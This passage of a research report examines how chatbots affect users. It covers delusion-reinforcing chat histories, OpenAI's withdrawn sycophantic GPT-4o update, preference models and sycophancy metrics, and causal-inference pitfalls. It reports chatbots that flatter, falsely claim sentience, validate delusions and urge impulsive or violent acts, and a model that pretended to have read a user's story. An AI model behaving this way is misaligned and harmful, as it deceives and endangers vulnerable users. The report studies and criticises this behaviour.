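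The Replika forum had more than 82,000 members in December 2025, while the app had reached about 30 million users by 2024. The study therefore describes the small minority of users who talk publicly about their companions. These users may be unusually attached to their companions, and are unlikely to include people who tried the app briefly and quit.

### Chat histories from people who became delusional

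Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues collected chat histories from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. Some participants came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences, and journalists referred others. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 per person. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations account for much of the total.

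The histories give more detail than a survey could about how the delusions developed. Nine participants had pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether AI was sentient. One first used the chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

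Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label every message using a set of 28 codes. Based on these labels, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages contained claims or suggestions of sentience. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for instance by treating an idea as the basis of a multibillion-dollar business.

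These percentages can't be compared with the rates that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, because Moore and colleagues selected people who had already suffered harm. They also excluded histories that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why all 19 participants had delusional conversations.

The labels are only moderately reliable. The researchers checked 560 messages, and Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% (kappa = 0.566). For messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, kappa was only 0.08, little better than chance. Two researchers also reviewed every message Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

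Some of the paper's figures conflict. One passage says chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases after a user expressed violent thoughts, while another says 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence (16.7%). The paper also puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another.

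The chatbots' effect on these users' beliefs is harder to establish. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This suggests that the chatbots went along with users' romantic language, but it doesn't show that this made users more deluded.

Messages of romantic interest also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues initially say that such messages could either promote long conversations or result from them, but they conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". The correlation doesn't justify that conclusion, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may both express affection and keep talking.

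The study has no comparison group. To find out which chatbot behaviours are dangerous, researchers would also need the chat histories of people who used a chatbot just as much without becoming delusional, since these people might have received just as much flattery. Even then, researchers would need to know about participants' mental health before they started using the chatbot. Moore and colleagues mostly lacked diagnoses and other health information, and only four of the 19 participants gave their age and gender.

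Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions over long periods. Journalists confirmed some of the events that participants described, which makes it harder to dismiss the histories as role-play. About 81% of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, although the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants.

### Changes in words, actions and opinions

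An assistant may change what people write without changing what they think. Someone on r/politics might ask ChatGPT for a reply to a post and publish the result without caring much about it. The reply could be more partisan than anything that person would have written alone, even if their opinions stayed the same. Wang and colleagues say that their results concern the views people expressed on the platform, not their underlying beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues overlook this caveat when they cite the study as measuring how interactions with models altered users' ideological viewpoints.

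Changes in what people write and in what they believe can still be related. Yang cites research in which writing assistants with a political slant changed both the views in users' texts and the attitudes users reported afterwards. A person who publishes a more extreme comment may later come to agree with it, but researchers can't tell from public posts alone whether this has happened.

An assistant can also change what people do without changing what they want. Yang tested this in an experiment with 360 participants. In one condition, the assistant wrote a letter of suspension instead of following an instruction to cancel. Three-quarters of participants sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The others may have changed their minds or decided that a suspension was good enough. But a record of letters sent would have misrepresented what those 11 wanted.

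A change in a population is different from a change in its members. Suppose that moderates and partisans each write 100 comments a month on a forum. If the partisans start writing 50% more, their share of the comments rises from 50% to 60%, and the forum looks more polarised although nobody has changed their mind. An increase of this size is realistic, because Wang and colleagues found that the typical active author's monthly comments rose by about 50%. They reduced the problem by comparing each author's comments with that author's earlier ones. Conversely, if half of a population moves left and the other half moves right by the same amount, the average stays the same even though everyone has changed.

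None of the three observational studies establishes that using an assistant changed people's political opinions, and none tracked heavy users' opinions through repeated surveys. Moore and colleagues have the most direct evidence about beliefs, but it comes from people selected because their beliefs had become delusional. Carrillo and colleagues asked the same people about their opinions over four weeks, but the participants were debating assigned topics, and there was no comparison group without AI. A panel survey could fill part of this gap by asking regular users, occasional users and non-users the same questions over several years. It would be most useful if participants also shared records of their use.

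### What access outsiders have

Because outsiders have limited data, much of the evidence about ordinary use comes from companies studying their own products. Even if the companies' researchers are careful and honest, their employers decide which questions they can study, which data they can keep and whether the public sees the results. OpenAI's study of emotional use, for example, had no classifier for sycophancy, which an outsider with access to the conversations could have added.

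Financial independence is also a matter of degree. Moore and colleagues work mostly at universities, but they received a gift from OpenAI and free model access from OpenAI and Google. The support doesn't appear to have softened their conclusions, which are highly critical of chatbots. They have published their labelling tool, but they won't release the full chat histories because that could expose the participants, so other researchers can't fully check their results either.

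Anthropic's 2026 pilot for outside researchers improves on public collections because it includes chats from people who would never volunteer them. But Anthropic controls the system and can end the pilot.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data they need to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. They apply through a national regulator. The rule covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. For the rule to cover an AI assistant with that many users, the Commission would first have to decide that the assistant, or a part of it such as its search function, belongs to one of these categories.

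Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure databases. They also ask for borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but no harm followed. These could provide part of the comparison group their study lacks. Researchers could then examine whether claims of sentience, for instance, are more common in conversations that end in harm than in equally intense conversations that don't.

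## What did the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 reveal about live metrics?

In April 2025, OpenAI had much of the data that outside researchers lack, including user ratings, usage records and a randomised live test. It still released a version of ChatGPT that it had to withdraw within days because the assistant flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had not detected the problem in the live test because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

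According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

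ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the assistant praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These faults could matter far more than excessive praise to someone deciding whether to leave a boyfriend.

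### How the training may have gone wrong

OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's resulting behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

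The April update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

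Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the reward initially consists only of the primary signal, and two proposed changes would each move 20% of the weight to user approval.

| Answer | Primary score | Approval score | Reward with one change (80/20) | Reward with both changes (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
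| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank answer still earns the higher reward when only one of the changes is made, but the flattering answer earns more when both are made, and training would begin to favour it. Testing the changes separately would not have revealed this problem.

The update combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including to memory. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. To measure how much the ratings contributed, the company could train the same update without them and compare the two models. Its post-mortem reports no such comparison, so the claim that the ratings contributed remains a plausible explanation from people who know the system well.

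### What the checks before launch found

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways, and the results conflicted.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
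| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after talking to the model at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process had no such test | No result |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but this work was not part of the launch process.

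The company therefore had to choose between following good metrics and heeding the unease of a few testers. It followed the metrics, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It said the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a harsher account from the New York Times. In it, an update known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against releasing it because it was too sycophantic. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI had been correctly warned about the problem before launch but gave more weight to return visits. In both accounts, the update did well on live metrics, but people who had talked to the model had doubts.

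### Why a randomised test can still mislead

An A/B test estimates the effect of a new version by comparing two averages:

estimated effect = average outcome with the new version − average outcome with the old version

Random assignment deals with confounding, the main weakness of comparisons between heavy and light users. But a randomized test shows the effect only on the outcomes the company measures. OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and usage, so its test could show whether the update made people like ChatGPT more or use it differently, but not whether it made their beliefs less accurate.

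Approval can even rise because of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people try each version, and 100 in each group bring up a false belief. The old version corrects them, and 40 of the 100 approve of its answer. The new version tells them they are right, and 80 approve. In each group, 630 of the other 900 people approve. Overall approval rises from 67% to 71%. The new version caused this increase, all of which came from people whose false beliefs it confirmed.

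A small test would have trouble detecting rare harms even if it measured the right outcome. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 people in each group would have about seven cases per group in a week. If the update doubled the number to 14 in one group, the difference would not be statistically significant.

The length of a test also matters. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy being called brilliant at first, but find it tiresome or stop believing it a few days later.

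Public complaints revealed the sycophancy that the A/B test had missed, perhaps because people saw absurd answers that others had received and judged them more critically than praise for their own ideas. However, complaints are also a selective measure, since users who mistook the flattery for an honest opinion had no reason to complain. A less obvious form of sycophancy might have raised the same metrics without causing an outcry.

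### Did the update change its users?

OpenAI admitted that the model's behaviour had changed, and many users reported it, so the evidence for the change is good. There is much less evidence about how it affected people, and no published study appears to have estimated the update's effect on users' beliefs, decisions or relationships.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, places the update on a timeline of what the public knew about sycophancy and emotional engagement. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks how Reddit users' opinions of AI models change around new releases. These public reactions show what people think of a product, but not whether it influenced them. Someone may post that ChatGPT has become insufferable even though it hasn't changed any of their other opinions, and someone it did persuade may never post at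 all.

Laboratory studies make it plausible that sycophancy affects users. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that talking to sycophantic models made people less willing to repair conflicts with others. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with either a chatbot that always echoed their beliefs or one that corrected their mistakes. This comparison isolates the influence of sycophancy, but a chatbot that never disagrees is an extreme case. The size of its effect can't simply be applied to the April update, which made an existing assistant more agreeable by an amount that OpenAI has not published.

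Outside researchers would also struggle to repeat the comparison with the original models. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers dates from November 2024, five months before the update. OpenAI could have used its own records to compare people who received the update at different times, but the rollout took only about a day. Most people had the April version for less than a week, so repeated exposure had little time to have any effect.

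Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they objected when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company restored it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and that others needed more time to move their work to a new model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Making a model less sycophantic may also make some users like it less, which is a problem for any company that relies on approval. But the protests are weak evidence that people missed being flattered, because users also objected to GPT-5 for other reasons. Reddit comments in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* include a complaint that GPT-5 had pretended to read a user's story.

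### How users rated conversations that might mislead them

Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Anthropic's data supports the view that it isn't confined to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues used the feedback data from their study of trends to examine how users had rated conversations with disempowerment potential. For each type of distortion, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in conversations with moderate or severe potential to the share in all rated conversations.

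Users rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average for all three types: beliefs, value judgments and actions. Conversations with signs of actualised distortion split by type:

| Type of distortion | Potential (moderate or severe) | Actualised |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

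Regret explains much of this pattern. A user's regret is often one of the signs of actualised value or action distortion, and people who regret an exchange tend to give it a thumbs-down. Users with a distorted view of reality mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied. A company that trained a model on such ratings would discourage the harms users had noticed but reward responses that left them with false beliefs they hadn't recognised.

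The results don't establish that the potential for distortion made people like a conversation. Users rated the answers they got, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so someone may have given a thumbs-up for a well-written email in an exchange that also contained bad advice. The classifier may also treat an enthusiastic reply, such as "you've opened my eyes", as evidence that a user has adopted a false belief. People who write such replies are probably more likely to click the thumbs-up, so the way the classifier identifies distortion would itself create some of the association.

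Timing could account for part of the difference too. Thumbs-up ratings and flagged conversations both became more common over the study period. Suppose that users approved of 77% of conversations in the first half of the year and 83% in the second, whether or not they were flagged, and that the number of flags doubled between the halves. The approval rate would be 80% overall but 81% for flagged conversations, even though users had no preference for them. Comparing conversations within the same month would remove this error. The subject of the conversation is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across subjects.

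Despite these problems, the ratings help show what can be missed by measuring approval. Sharma and colleagues argue that if users had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it, they would have rated the flagged conversations lower. The ratings also fit OpenAI's explanation of the April update, but they can't confirm it because they come from a different company's users.

### What a preference model rewards

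Developers often use a preference model instead of training directly on raw ratings. The model learns to predict which answers people prefer, then scores new answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would reward answers that support disempowerment, such as a direct verdict when a user asks the AI to make a moral decision for them.

To get prompts that could provoke these answers, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message such as a claim to confirm or a request to be told what to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote ten replies to each, under instructions that encouraged disempowering behaviour. A grading model identified the conversations that most often produced such replies, and the researchers used these to select 360 for the test.

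For each of the 360, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies. The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, in which the preference model scores *N* replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger *N* gives the preference model more choice, so any preference it has should show more clearly.

Suppose that a share *p* of the possible replies to a prompt supports disempowerment. The chance that the winning reply does so depends on how the preference model chooses:

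| Preference model | Chance that the winning reply supports disempowerment | With *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids such replies | *p*^*N* | 6.25% |
| Is indifferent to them | *p* | 50% |
| Always selects them | 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* | 93.75% |

For comparison, Sharma and colleagues included preference models that always avoided or always selected disempowering replies. They then tested a standard preference model, about the size of Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Having this model choose from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that supported disempowerment, so on average it neither strongly favored nor strongly avoided such replies.

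The preference model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, which is better than the raw ratings would suggest. But it gave little protection against them either, although its training was supposed to encourage honesty and discourage harm. An average can also hide differences between prompts. The model might have rewarded flattery in conversations about relationships and penalised it in conversations about medicine, so that the two effects cancelled out in the average.

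The artificial prompts don't represent ordinary use, and the researchers chose them because they tended to produce bad answers. The results depend on the same noisy grader that treated two replies about a toddler's tantrum differently because of their wording. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior far more than picking the best of 32 replies does, so a preference too weak to appear in this test could still build up during training.

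### What OpenAI changed after the rollback

OpenAI's new launch rules addressed its mistake fairly directly. In May 2025, the company committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes have volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so it promised to explain the known limitations of small updates too.

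A less reassuring promise, from OpenAI's first statement, was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. This should help with flattery that people tire of or advice they later regret, but it would do little for a man who still believes six months later that his colleagues are spying on him and is still grateful to ChatGPT for confirming it.

OpenAI reported a more useful measurement when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored model responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI had earlier relied on system prompt changes for the GPT-4o model that stayed in service after the rollback, but these affect a model's answers less than further training does.

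On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), while gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, scored 0.052, about 64% lower. The slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. In that sample, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

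The live test used a much better outcome measure than the tests before the April launch, because it assessed what the assistant wrote as well as whether people liked it. The offline and live results were similar, which suggests that the fixed messages were a reasonable guide to ordinary conversations. But OpenAI calls the live results preliminary and gives only relative changes. A fall of 69% could mean that sycophantic responses went from 10% of all responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o, so the results don't show how GPT-5 compares with the model withdrawn in April.

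A model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid the phrases that the grader recognises while still telling people what they want to hear. If the live measurement used a similar grader, it would miss the same responses and exaggerate the improvement. The system card doesn't explain how the two graders were related. Ratings by people who had no part in the training would be a better check, particularly if they looked for subtle agreement with false claims.

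### Measurement in 2026

OpenAI has since added tests on emotional reliance and mental health. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, it reported that an updated default model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI built the new tests around situations its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. A new model could pass far more of these tests even if the situations they cover almost never arise.

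Most published results still come from outside live use. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that its system cards describe offline evaluations unless otherwise stated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which a simulated user deliberately pressures the model, so the results depend on how closely that user resembles someone in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes more tests based on difficult real conversations, including tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the safety categories in its main benchmark after launch to see how the model performs in live use.

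Anthropic measured sycophancy in ordinary conversations for its 2026 study of personal guidance. It sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, which stops a few very active people from dominating the results. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the sycophancy rate was 9% across all guidance conversations, but 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The overall rate alone would have hidden these two weak points.

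Anthropic also prepared training data on personal guidance for its newer models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. The classifier can count an answer as sycophantic even if the user liked it. But it measures Claude's answers, and the number of people who end up with a false belief could fall by much less than half if those who most want agreement keep rephrasing a question until they get it.

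## Why do differences between users not show what the assistant caused?

A company that wants to know how its assistant affects people will often start by comparing users. For example, it can check whether people who talk to ChatGPT for an hour a day are lonelier than people who open it once a week. This comparison is easy to run and can cover millions of accounts, but the two groups would probably differ even if ChatGPT had never affected anyone.

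### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes, the results that the same person would have under different conditions. Suppose researchers score everyone's emotional dependence from 0 to 100. Call a person's score Y(1) if she becomes a heavy user and Y(0) if she remains a light user. The effect of heavy use on her is Y(1) − Y(0), but researchers only ever see Y(1) for heavy users and Y(0) for light users. The difference they can calculate is therefore

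observed difference = average Y(1) of heavy users − average Y(0) of light users

Subtracting the heavy users' average Y(0) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two parts:

observed difference = (average Y(1) of heavy users − average Y(0) of heavy users) + (average Y(0) of heavy users − average Y(0) of light users)

The first bracketed term is the average effect of heavy use on the people who became heavy users. The second is the difference that would exist between the groups without heavy use. Both terms include heavy users' Y(0), which nobody can observe, so the data alone can't show how much of the observed difference heavy use caused.

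In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 20% are lonely. Lonely people score 60 and everyone else scores 30, however much they use the assistant. 40% of the lonely people are heavy users, compared with 10% of the others.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people (score 60) | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Other people (score 30) | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Average score | 45 | 34.3 | 36 |

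Heavy users score 10.7 points higher on average, although heavy use changed nobody's score. The whole gap comes from loneliness, because half the heavy users are lonely but only a seventh of the light users are. Economists often call this kind of gap selection bias, while epidemiologists call it confounding.

Studying more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 within each group, a study of 1,000 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7.3 to 14.1 for the gap. With 100,000 people, the interval would shrink to about 10.4 to 11.1. Unusually high and low scores cancel out in a large sample, but the bias from loneliness remains because the heavy users still include the same excess of lonely people.

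The same problem arises within a conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to single messages, since an assistant's reply depends on what the user has already written. Suppose researchers compare women whom the assistant told to leave a boyfriend with women whom it told to talk to him. The first group may have described worse behaviour or pressed harder for a verdict, and may have been closer to leaving anyway. Comparing only conversations with the same history helps, but it isolates the effect of the reply only if the reply doesn't depend on anything outside that history that also predicts the user's outcome. An assistant that remembers earlier chats could easily break this condition, because its reply may reflect facts missing from the transcript.

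### When the outcome comes first

Loneliness can cause heavy chatbot use as well as result from it. Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes in connection.

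The result therefore depended on how they measured loneliness. The headline claim in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier" is too strong. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says only that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes an earlier study in which mental health problems had a long-term effect on dependence on AI, but dependence had no effect on mental health problems.

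Reverse causation usually makes an assistant look more harmful than it is, because people in distress seek it out. It can also hide harm, because someone who becomes severely depressed might stop using the assistant as they withdraw from other activities, and would then count as a light user.

Surveying people twice doesn't necessarily show which change came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to artificial characters, about a year apart. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the start tended to stay more engaged, and those who were more engaged at the end had lower well-being. But engagement at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The association was indirect, through engagement at the second survey, when well-being was also measured. Zhang and colleagues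 suggest that chatbots displaced time with other people, but they measured that time only in the second survey. The data would look the same if users whose closest friends moved away during the year then saw fewer people, felt worse and turned to chatbots.

The friend's departure is a life event that changes both use and outcome. The Star reports that Folk and Dunn tracked major events, such as break-ups and relocation, to make sure they didn't affect the results. This helps with the events they tracked, but not with a quarrel or a relationship that slowly fails. Distressing events mostly make the assistant look harmful. A new job could make it look helpful, since someone might use the assistant more for work while making new friends at the job.

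### Who enters the data and who stays

Because Phang and colleagues added people to their heavy-use group on a day of peak use, regression to the mean makes a later fall likely. If one day's use has a correlation of *r* with use on a later day, and the average and spread stay the same, then

expected later use = average use + *r* × (use on the peak day − average use)

Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a day, *r* is 0.5, and someone enters the study after sending 200 in a day. Her expected later use is 20 + 0.5 × 180, or 110 messages a day, a fall of almost half even if nothing else changes. Selecting people on a peak day therefore makes heavy use appear to fade by itself and can hide a real increase. If the company introduced a reminder to take breaks soon after she entered, the reminder would seem to work. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli, 2026) notes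 a related error in research on job training. Earnings dip just before people enrol, so their later recovery looks like an effect of the course.

Dropout can bias a result in either direction. Suppose half of all heavy users and half of all light users are doing well, and every light user completes the final survey. If half of the heavy users who are doing well drop out, only 33% of the remaining heavy users will be doing well. If half of those doing badly drop out instead, the figure will be 67%.

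In the Character.AI study, only 439 of 1,182 participants returned. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment platform, so much of the loss may have been unrelated to chatbots. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They used the first survey to estimate each person's probability of returning, converted it into a number that is larger for people less likely to return, and included that number in their models of well-being. The method is most convincing when researchers can find something that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The strongest predictor of returning was the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, but people who do many online tasks may also spend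 less time with others, which the study treats as a cause of lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues accept that the correction can't remove bias from traits they didn't observe.

Random assignment doesn't prevent dropout either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or for one day. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Money may explain the gap, because participants who complied earned a bonus of $80 for two weeks but $5.71 for one day. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to remaining participants of the kinds that tended to leave. That adjustment works only if those who left and those who stayed didn't differ in any relevant way the researchers hadn't recorded.

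Voluntary surveys can exaggerate a difference between two groups even when attachment affects response rates equally in both. Suppose 20% of heavy users and 10% of light users feel attached to the assistant. In both groups, 30% of attached users answer a pop-up survey, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among those who answer, about 43% of heavy users and 25% of light users are attached, so the survey shows a gap of 18 percentage points when the true gap is 10. If embarrassment instead made attached users less likely than others to answer, the survey would understate both the attachment and the gap. Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness.

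### Choosing a model, and changing it for everyone

Users often choose between models, so a comparison of two models is also a comparison of the people who prefer them. Someone who wants agreement will tend to pick the more agreeable model. Its users could then hold more false beliefs even if both models had the same effect, making the agreeable model look worse than it is. A cautious person might choose the model with the better safety record, making that model look safer than it is. On ChatGPT, users' choice of voice or text probably explains much of the gap in emotional cues between the two kinds of conversation, since Phang and colleagues found no clear difference between voice and text users when they assigned people at random.

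A company can avoid this problem by updating the model for everyone, but the user base may change at the same time. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of students' conversations and 3% of other people's, both before and after an update in September. If students' share of conversations rises from 20% to 40% that month, the overall rate falls from 2.6% to 2.2%, and the update seems to have made the assistant safer. If students had been leaving for the summer instead, the update would have seemed harmful. The increase in flagged Claude conversations after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is hard to interpret for this reason.

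An update may change who uses the assistant, for example if a warmer model attracts lonelier people. Researchers who adjust for this change can estimate how the update affects a given person, but not its total effect on the platform, which includes the change in users. They need to decide which effect they want to estimate before adjusting.

Outside researchers may not know when a model has changed. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal updates or moderation policies. Participants completed their first survey between September 2024 and September 2025 and their second between August 2025 and May 2026, so they may have used different versions of the product between surveys.

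All these comparisons also assume that one person's use doesn't affect another person's outcome. Zhang and colleagues question this assumption, because a user who gives more time to an AI companion gives less to family and friends. If the hypothetical woman stops calling her sister, the sister may become lonelier even if she never uses the app. Suppose heavy use raises a person's loneliness by 4 points and a close friend's by 2. If every light user has one close friend who is a heavy user, the gap between heavy and light users is 2 points, half the effect on heavy users. Influence between people can also exaggerate a benefit. If an assistant helps its users win jobs that other applicants would have got, the gap between the groups is larger than the gain to society.

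### Why adjusting for a consequence of use can create bias

Researchers who want to compare similar people can be misled if they match them on time spent with the assistant, because that time may depend on which version people received. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 100 people to text and 100 to voice. Each group contains 50 lonely people, who score 60 for dependence, and 50 others, who score 30. Neither version changes anyone's score. Lonely people talk for a long time with either version, while half of the others do so with voice and none do with text. Among people who talk for a long time, the average score is therefore 60 with text and 50 with voice, so voice appears to reduce dependence.

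| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people who talk for a long time | 50 | 50 |
| Others who talk for a long time | 0 | 25 |
| Others who talk briefly | 50 | 25 |
| Average score of those who talk for a long time | 60 | 50 |
| Average score of the whole group | 45 | 45 |

The full voice and text groups have the same average dependence, which correctly shows that voice has no effect. Among people who talk for a long time, however, voice seems to reduce dependence by 10 points, because only voice led less dependent people to talk that long. This error could help explain why the first version of the OpenAI and MIT trial, which adjusted for daily time, reported less dependence with voice than with text.

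Adjusting for a consequence of using the assistant can also hide a real effect. If an assistant makes people lonelier by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends, comparing only people who see their friends equally often will not show that harm.

Researchers sometimes examine such consequences deliberately, to learn how an effect happens. Zhao and colleagues found that the two-week break from AI reduced loneliness. In an exploratory analysis, more socialising and greater satisfaction with it after one week accounted for part of the reduction. But they assigned only the break at random, and people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have socialised more. The evidence that socialising explains part of the effect is therefore weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

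### What the usual remedies assume

| Remedy | What researchers compare | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Heavy users with light users who have similar recorded traits | No unrecorded trait affects both use and outcome, and every heavy user has a comparable light user |
| Regression | All users, after a formula removes the estimated contribution of recorded traits | No unrecorded trait affects both use and outcome, and the formula describes the relationships correctly |
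| Within-person comparison | The same person during heavier and lighter use | Nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time |
| Negative control | The real result with one that the assistant can't have caused | The same bias affects both results |
| Sensitivity analysis | The result before and after allowing for a hypothetical hidden trait | The assumed strength of the trait is realistic |

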